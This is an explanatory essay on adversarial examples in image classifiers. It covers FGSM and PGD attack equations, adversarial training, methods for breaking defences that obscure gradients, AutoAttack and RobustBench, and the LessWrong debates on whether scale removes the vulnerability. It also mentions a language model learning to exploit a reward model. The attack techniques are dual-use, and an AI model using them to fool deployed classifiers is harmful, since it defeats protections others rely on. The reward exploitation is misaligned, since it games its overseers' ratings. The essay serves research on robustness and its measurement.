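# Did more data, larger models or new architectures remove adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers?

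## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and the narrow-defect view

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Since the early 2010s the best ones have been neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of arithmetic. Their adjustable numbers, called weights, are tuned by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, people could not tell their altered pictures from the originals. A picture built to fool one network often also fooled others with a different design or different training data.

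From the mid-2010s, some researchers expected adversarial vulnerability to fade as classifiers improved through more data, larger networks and new architectures. Testing this requires making adversarial examples and measuring how well a model resists them. Making the examples turned out to be easy, but the field took about seven years to get the measurement roughly right.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

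A loss function measures how wrong a network's output is on a given picture. Training uses the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to adjust each weight to lower it. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same calculation works on the pixels. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and shifts the pixels slightly in those directions.

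*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear classifier to explain why changes too small to notice can have an effect. A linear classifier multiplies every colour value in a picture by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the picture scores +0.6, so the classifier labels it "cat". An attacker then changes every value by 8/255, about 0.031, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003 on average, but the 3,072 changes together lower it by 0.96. The score drops to −0.36 and the classifier labels the picture "dog".

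In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the change to each value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Only n grows with the size of the picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with weights of the same size, changing each value by one step out of 255 would shift its score by 5.9. Random noise moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change in the small picture, the score would typically move by about 0.02.

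Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The pixel changes were large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily.

For a neural network, which is not linear, the attacker uses the gradient where the linear case used the weights. The fast gradient sign method moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

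x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. After a single step of this kind, a network had an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from such results that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this explanation for real networks, because the function bent noticeably more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear case explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but leaves open why trained networks are so easy to attack.

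### Budgets, PGD and adversarial training

An attack needs a limit on how much it can alter an image, called the perturbation budget (ε), because replacing the pictured object with another would trivially change the classifier's answer. Researchers usually state the budget in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of ℓ∞ 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The other common norm, ℓ2, measures the overall size of the change across the image. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both in their original form and in every altered version within the budget.

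Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a model and counting the images it still classifies correctly, because computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). The measured figure is an upper bound, since a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower it (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so the usual test is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence.

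The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. If a colour value differs from the original picture by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. PGD is therefore the fast gradient sign method applied in small steps, with this correction after each. It is very effective against an undefended model, meaning one trained in the ordinary way. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained such a network to 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 20 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

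Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on picture x, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and updates the weights using the attacked versions. Each step needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, which they called "still far from satisfactory".

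The method is slow because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a weight update. With K steps, training takes roughly K + 1 times the computation. Shafahi and colleagues put the slowdown at between 3 and 30 times. In their comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418. Their variant removes most of this overhead by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up. It reached 46.82% accuracy under the 20-step attack after 785 minutes of training.

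*Fast is better than free* (2020) reduced the computation further by using a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had found that training against one-step attacks at large perturbation budgets gave no resistance to PGD. Starting the attack from a random point fixed this, and the network reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, though the method could still collapse, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic overfitting". None of these faster methods removed the loss of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks of Shafahi and colleagues lost 8 to 9 points or more in reaching that level of robustness.

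### Why early figures were too high

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and for several years most of the others were less robust than reported. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them made the gradient less useful to an attacker, so PGD failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

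One common defence passed the picture through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treated it as if it had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack. Against defences that randomly transform the picture, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed symptoms that should have alerted the original evaluators, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack failing on some images even when it could change them without limit. Adversarial training showed none of these symptoms and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

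Evaluations could be wrong even when the defence used no trick. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its classifications.

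Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. The first uses the cross-entropy loss, and the second uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the output scores, not gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks can expose weaknesses that one would miss. For example, a CIFAR-10 defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020 kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

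Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang fell from its reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points and ended at 44.04%. Robustness figures from before 2020 therefore warrant caution, especially those for defences other than adversarial training.

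### RobustBench and the criticism of 2021

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, limits perturbations to ℓ∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features mostly hinder the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Each entry needs a public paper, and the leaderboard also shows the result of any other attack that gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack. AutoAttack prints a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack does noticeably better than its other three attacks, a sign that something is wrong with the gradients. A model by Xiao and colleagues prompted this warning. Their paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it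 to 7.4%.

That case shows that any fixed test has limits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried attacks tailored to them, and concluded that nobody can automate this tailoring. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a partial exception, a tool that searches for a tailored attack by itself. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark.

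In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argued that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a poor guide to practical robustness, because AutoAttack at 8/255 changes pictures so heavily that a simple filter would catch them. Their detector splits a picture into its spatial frequencies and passes the result to a standard statistical classifier. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on every image, but the better version of the detector, which looked only at the pictures, caught all the altered ones. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that seek the smallest change that will fool the network, got past it 53% and 43% of the time. The paper also argued that results on tiny pictures may not carry over to large ones, because the detector missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack when ImageNet pictures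 were shrunk to 32 pixels across, but only about 4% at 64 pixels. The paper's 2024 revision adds that human observers can also spot the changes.

A detector that does little better than a coin toss against DeepFool has learned to recognise the traces of certain attacks, and an attacker who knows about it will use another. AutoAttack is also designed to test whether the classifier's answer can change within the budget, not to evade a detector. Some months earlier, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) had proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. If a detector either rejects or correctly labels every altered picture within distance ε, it can be used to build a classifier that is robust within ε/2. When the detector rejects a picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns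 that label. The original picture, which the detector accepts, is in that range, so the search can always succeed. Any accepted picture in that range is also within ε of the original, so its label is right. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the result can be used to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best result without extra data was about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied robustness far beyond the state of the art, and later attacks had already broken many of them.

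This reply defends the measurement better than it defends the measurement's link to practice. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓ∞ changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism and prefers milder attacks for its main tests, because AutoAttack pushed nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy and left little to compare. It still reports AutoAttack results as an important benchmark. The narrower measurement is the one that matters for judging whether ordinary progress removed the vulnerability, since it tests whether a model's answer changes when any reasonable viewer would say the picture still shows the same thing.

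### Two readings of the same failure

According to the narrow-defect view, adversarial examples reveal a limited flaw in machine perception and are weak evidence about whether AI systems learn what their builders intended. On this view, the classifier has more or less learned what a cat is, and its remaining errors are on images that never occur among ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in a similar spirit that they regarded knowledge of the flaw "as an opportunity to fix it". FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reports in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that people in its field often assumed the problem would go away naturally as systems became more capable and general, though FAR.AI doubted this.

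The rival view is that learned functions differ from the intended ones wherever someone searches for a difference. Training constrains a network on images like those in the training set but leaves it largely unconstrained on other images, which an attacker can search efficiently using gradients. This view also goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but fake away from it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry as a machine that was supposed to recognise birds but instead learned "a squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds.

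Salvatore and colleagues describe this geometrically. They take the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions the set extends in. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in roughly 20 directions, but for an undefended network the set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Almost any picture, including pure noise, is therefore close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat". They call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment" in perception, and suspect that it may be even harder to get the intended behaviour from systems that take in arbitrary text and images.

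Some findings fit either reading. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that tiny changes can destroy. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, labeled with the classes the attack had aimed for, and it did well on ordinary test pictures, so the patterns do help predict labels in ordinary pictures. One can take this as proof that networks learn something other than what people intended. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes it as a hopeful sign, since a known cause may have a remedy in better or more compute-intensive methods. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates such cases from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

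The narrow-defect view gives reason to expect ordinary progress to solve the problem, since more data and better training usually fill in blind spots in one set of weights. A classifier whose internal representations were as good as a person's should also be no easier to fool than a person. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found some theoretical support for this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They studied an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, and proved a bound that ties any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. On that task, vulnerability follows from the amount of test error, and reducing the error pushes the nearest mistake further away. The error may have to be very small, since one of their networks made no mistakes on 10 million random points and still had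 errors that a search could find. But if photographs behave like the spheres, undefended models should rise above 0% robust accuracy as their clean accuracy improves.

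## What was predicted: two exchanges about scale, in 2018 and 2022

Many people in AI safety assumed that adversarial examples would fade as models grew, but few wrote down a prediction under their own name. Two of the clearest records are comment threads on LessWrong, a forum long used to debate the risks of advanced AI. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, disagreed there about whether more computing power would solve the problem. In 2022, a similar disagreement arose in the comments on an essay by the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman.

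### Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2018

Christiano had proposed that people build advanced AI by training an AI assistant with modest abilities to act in ways they approve of, using it to help them train a more capable one, and repeating the process. The plan could fail if training produces a system that only mostly does what its trainers wanted. On 1 July 2018 Alex Zhu posted a list of questions and answers about the plan, and Yudkowsky raised several objections in the comments.

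Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned. He meant inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data, but that the network handles in a way its makers never intended. He cited adversarial examples as evidence that existing networks had them. He predicted that the squiggles would still be there when people began trying to use machine learning to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. He thought a powerful intelligence would still be able to find squiggles in any competitive method based on gradient descent that Ian Goodfellow had produced by then, though he would happily recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to try. He also thought that more computing power would not be enough, at least "in bounded in-universe amounts".

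Yudkowsky compared the problem to generative adversarial networks (GANs), Goodfellow's method in which one network makes fake pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs were known for being unstable. Yudkowsky argued that if gradient descent reproduced intended behaviour as faithfully as Christiano's plan needed, GANs would have worked at the first attempt and become very stable within six months. Christiano replied that, by Goodfellow's account, they worked the night Goodfellow thought of them. Christiano didn't mind a lot of tinkering, provided the work did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and could go on alongside it. He compared this to a cryptography library, which takes effort to get right but can then keep up with faster computers if someone raises a security setting. He put the chance that AI alignment scales this well at more than one in three,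 and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten. Those figures are for alignment as a whole, and neither man gave one for image classifiers.

Christiano also said he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. If a model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, its makers can retrain it on those inputs and repeat until the errors stop. He worried more about cases where even a few errors would be disastrous, and hoped that a system could stay well clear of disasters without matching its makers' intentions exactly everywhere.

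His guess about adversarial examples was that classifying every slightly altered version of natural pictures correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most natural pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked, "Do you want to make the opposite prediction?"

The guess has a geometric rationale. A picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, and an ordinary classifier has to find a boundary that separates the points of different classes. A robust classifier also has to keep every picture an attacker could reach from a point on the same side as that point. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of ℓ∞ 8/255, the reachable pictures fill a 3,072-dimensional cube around it. The centre of each face is 0.031 from the original picture, while each corner is 1.74 away, about 55 times as far.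 A boundary that separates the points may therefore still cut through many of the cubes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives this as the reason robust classification generally needs larger models.

Christiano said that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and set no upper limit on either. Yudkowsky said that no feasible amount of computing power would suffice. Both would be right if adversarial training worked only at an infeasible scale. Both claims are also hard to refute, because a defender of Christiano can attribute any failure to too small a network, and a defender of Yudkowsky can respond to any success by saying that a cleverer attacker would still fool the network. Testing the disagreement requires holding the attack constant and measuring how much computation each gain in robustness takes.

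In 2024, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously sided with Christiano, though it said it might still be too early to tell. Its main evidence was an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained classifiers against changes of up to 10 in the ℓ2 norm, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two ordinary ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, so these changes were large but still far short of replacing one picture with another. The altered pictures also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

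That is good evidence that adversarial training can bring a network's representation of a class closer to a person's. It is weaker evidence that the squiggles are gone, because an experiment on large changes doesn't measure how often the network still misclassifies pictures after small ones. A commenter on the essay added that adversarial training requires specifying what the attacker may do and what the right answer is afterwards. For photographs, both follow from a simple rule that any picture within a certain distance of a labelled one keeps its label. No such rule exists for an AI system that searches through all possible plans for one that looks good, which is the kind of case Yudkowsky had in mind.

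### Barak and Branwen, 2022

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, posted on 22 November 2022, Barak and Edelman argued that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning, and concluded that people helped by AI systems with short-term goals could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals. In the comments, a discussion of language models led to adversarial examples, though the essay was not about image classifiers. The two commenters were apparently Barak and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has long argued that many problems in AI can be solved by scaling up.

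Barak described a problem with training a language model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human ratings. At first, the real human ratings improve as well. With too much of this training they get worse, because the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model wrongly rates highly. Branwen answered that adversarial examples had been a much worse problem for GPT-2 than for its larger successor, GPT-3.

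They also disagreed over Go. Researchers had recently trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and Branwen doubted that the result meant much. Barak had heard of similar weaknesses in chess programs. He concluded that robustness to attack is much harder to achieve than ordinary performance and that the problem "does not simply go away on its own with scale", though more varied training data does prevent some kinds of attack.

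"I don't think we know that," Branwen replied. KataGo was tiny, with perhaps 10 million weights. Hardly anyone had studied how robustness changes with scale, and the little research available suggested that larger networks are more robust. Branwen also cited a theorem about the number of weights a robust network needs, and took it to mean that scaling far beyond the sizes then in use would be sufficient for robustness and might be necessary. No defence in the enormous literature had lasted more than a year or two, which suggested to Branwen that small networks might be impossible to defend.

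In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini speaks of "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defences. He adds that there is basically one way to make adversarial examples, gradient descent, so it is fairly straightforward to check whether a defence works. But the failures of these defences are weak evidence about whether larger networks are more robust. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined only made the gradient less useful to an attacker, and a larger network with the same defence would have had the same fault. Not every defence failed, either, since adversarial training kept most of its modest robustness in later tests.

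Barak replied similarly that the failure of defences for small models is no evidence that size alone will protect large ones. He also thought it unfair to compare a Go program with a language model by number of weights. As he recalled, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also had only hundreds of millions of weights.

Barak's main argument was that attacks differ from natural distribution shift, a change in the test images that nobody designed to fool the model, such as new photographs or sketches. He pointed to published plots in which models trained on more data coped better with natural shifts, while only adversarial training and similar measures helped much against attacks. However, the plots compared amounts of data, and Branwen had been talking about model size. Barak noticed this and assumed that "more model" and "more data" should have roughly similar effects. If they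 do not, his evidence does not test Branwen's suggestion about very large networks.

Branwen was right that the evidence was thin, at least for language models. Nearly two years later, FAR.AI published *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), which it believed was the first systematic study of the question for those models. Still, Barak's claim was better supported by the evidence they had in 2022. Branwen's case rested on a theorem and on the hope that much larger networks would behave differently from those already tested.

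### Two predictions that people often merge

"Scale will fix adversarial examples" can mean that undefended models become robust as they grow larger and train on more data. It can also mean that adversarial training, which gave only modest robustness on the networks of 2017, succeeds once the networks and datasets are large enough.

Scale would have to work differently under ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training never rewards a network for classifying an attacked picture correctly, so any robustness has to be a by-product of learning the classes better. Adversarial training rewards it directly, but the network may still be too small to learn the more complicated boundary, or may have seen too few pictures for that boundary to hold on new ones.

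Christiano's guess was about adversarial training, and he did not claim that undefended models would become robust. Yudkowsky's prediction covered any competitive method based on gradient descent, so it ruled out both routes. Barak denied only the first, and the plots he cited favoured adversarial training. Branwen said that robustness "does increase" with scale but did not specify how the models were trained, so the remark could support either prediction.

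For undefended models, the natural test is AutoAttack at the budgets that RobustBench uses. The prediction gains support if robust accuracy rises clearly above zero as models get larger and better, and stays there under attacks tailored to them. If the best undefended models stay near 0%, the claim that the problem goes away by itself is wrong, though models may still have become harder to fool. For example, if an attacker once had to change each colour value by half a step out of 255 and now needs a whole step, the model is twice as hard to fool, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is still zero. Detecting such progress requires testing smaller budgets or measuring the smallest change that works.

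The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is a more useful starting point. It was about 43 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than on clean images. Christiano's prediction is supported if that gap keeps shrinking as networks and datasets grow, and undermined if robust accuracy levels off while they are still growing. Robust accuracy need not reach 100%, since perturbations of this size might make some of these tiny images ambiguous even to people. If robust accuracy keeps rising, but so slowly that closing the gap would take more computation than anyone could buy, Christiano's sentence would still be literally true, but the result would favour Yudkowsky on the point they disagreed about.

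A good score against the attack used in training also doesn't show that the squiggles have gone. After the dispute over KataGo, researchers retrained it on positions from the attack that had beaten it, but with fairly little compute they could still train new opponents that reliably beat it. The equivalent check for an image classifier is to test it on kinds of alteration that were not used in its training.

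### How little else was written down

Apart from these two exchanges, named machine learning researchers seem to have made few dated predictions about scale and adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 of an opportunity to fix the flaw, but gave no date and did not say that larger models would do it. In 2023, FAR.AI described a common assumption that the problem would go away, but did not name anyone who held it. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* likewise names no one, and starts by saying that "one might hope" that larger models, with some safety training before release, will be much more robust. Professional forecasters did give numbers and deadlines, for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

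One of the researchers who attacked KataGo recalled that, before the project began, about half the people who privately offered an opinion thought the team was extremely unlikely to find a weakness. The other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident, and the researcher regretted not having surveyed them beforehand. The researcher had expected an attack to be possible but was unsure how hard it would be to find, partly because some results on image classifiers had shown that more pretraining data reduces vulnerability. After the experiments, the researcher expected scale to improve robustness less than they had previously thought.

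## More training data: the CIFAR-10 record

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially in 2017 correctly classified almost all of its training pictures under attack, but fewer than half of the test pictures. Statisticians call this gap overfitting, and the usual remedy is more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures, may be too small to train a standard network robustly. Over the next few years, other researchers added data in several ways, making CIFAR-10 the best-documented test of whether more data removes the vulnerability.

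### A theorem about two noisy classes

Schmidt and colleagues proved their result for an artificial task with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, which stand in for the colour values of a picture:

x = y·θ + σ·g

The label y is +1 or −1, the positive class is centred at θ and the negative class at −θ, and g is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, while the noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise can hide the difference between the classes on any single coordinate.

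One labelled example is still enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. When this classifier scores a new example, θ contributes about d in the right direction. The noise terms mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of size about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d at the permitted noise level. With high probability, the classifier mislabels at most 1% of new examples.

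The attack on the cat-and-dog classifier works here too. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, so changing every coordinate by ε lowers the score by about 0.8·ε·σ·d. This drop exceeds d once ε is above roughly 1.25/σ, and since σ can grow with d, smaller and smaller changes are enough. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the drop stays below d only if n exceeds about 0.64·ε²σ², which grows in proportion to ε²√d.

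A cleverer learning method cannot avoid most of this cost. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for any method, even one with unlimited computing power,

if n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d, then the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d)

where c is a constant. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so below this number of examples, learning achieves almost nothing against an attacker.

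The proof draws θ at random and estimates it from n examples. The best estimate, z, is the average of the examples (each multiplied by its label), shrunk towards zero to allow for the noise. Given only those n examples, new positive examples are expected to scatter around z and new negative ones around −z, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts z from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then scatter identically around zero, so no rule can separate them. The attack stays within the allowed limit as long as no coordinate of z is larger than ε. With few examples the coordinates of z are small, typically √(n/(σ²+n)), and the largest exceeds this by a factor that grows with the square root of log d. Solving for n gives the bound. Because one fixed change per class defeats every learning method, the model also reproduces the way adversarial examples transfer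 from one network to another.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Taken at face value, a factor of 55 would raise the number of training pictures needed from 50,000 to 2.8 million. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor would be 388. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the constants and the value of ε that would suit photographs are unknown, and log d alone is about 8 for CIFAR-10. Under the model, robust learning also fails almost completely below a threshold, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had already reached 44% accuracy under attack, compared with 10% for guessing among its ten classes.

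The number of examples needed for robust accuracy also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and matches the class's own pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robust accuracy too. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this explains why handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white, had been much easier to defend than photographs. Adding a rounding step to a digit classifier greatly reduced the data it needed for robust accuracy, but the same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

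They also trained networks on random fractions of real datasets. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness in *It Is All About Data* and also concluded that robust models need more examples than merely accurate ones. They cautioned that most of the mathematical results rely on simple artificial distributions like those described above.

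### Photographs from outside CIFAR-10

The first large gain came from another labelled dataset. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then for five more passes on CIFAR-10. The network was a Wide ResNet, the design behind most of the results in this section. The label WRN-28-10 means that it has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version, which gives it 36 million weights. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The two networks had almost the same clean accuracy. When tested later with AutoAttack, they scored 54.92% and 44.04%.

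The extra pictures probably account for only part of that difference. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures usually peaks and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training pictures. In early versions of the method, training continued past the peak. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, kept the weights from the peak, and measured 50.80% robust accuracy in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. By that comparison, ImageNet added about 4 points.

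The pretraining also had to be adversarial. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained without attacks, or with attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, the network did not become substantially robust. The subject of the pictures mattered much less. On a smaller network, leaving out the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered the score by only about 1 point.

In May 2019, two groups working independently found that extra pictures don't need labels from people. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from the observation that a robust classifier must give a stable answer around each picture, and that stability can be checked without knowing the right answer. Their loss function, which they took from a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, makes this explicit:

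loss = L(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x), p(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, p(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, x′ is any altered picture within the budget, and KL measures how much p(x) and p(x′) differ. The constant β sets the weight of the second term, which doesn't use the label.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pictures to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. They first removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Then they trained a classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for "none of these", and kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each of the ten. They labelled the new pictures with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and ran adversarial training on the old and new pictures together.

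With the extra images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack and 89.7% on clean images. Without them, the same architecture reached 54.1% and 84.5%, even with the weights from its peak. A later test with AutoAttack reduced the 62.5% to 59.53%. The decline after the peak also disappeared with the extra images, which supports the diagnosis of Schmidt and colleagues that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

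As a control experiment in the same paper, Carmon and colleagues trained an undefended network in the ordinary way on all 550,000 pictures. It reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 0.4 points better than with CIFAR-10 alone, but 0% robust accuracy. Using eleven times as much data had added about 8 points under adversarial training, but it gave the undefended network no measurable robustness at this budget. The dataset was still small compared with the web-scale collections used to train later models.

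Carmon and colleagues also tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of each picture and takes a vote. The extra pictures raised its guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at the smaller budget of 2/255. No future attack can lower guaranteed accuracy, so this gain does not depend on how strong the attacks of 2019 were.

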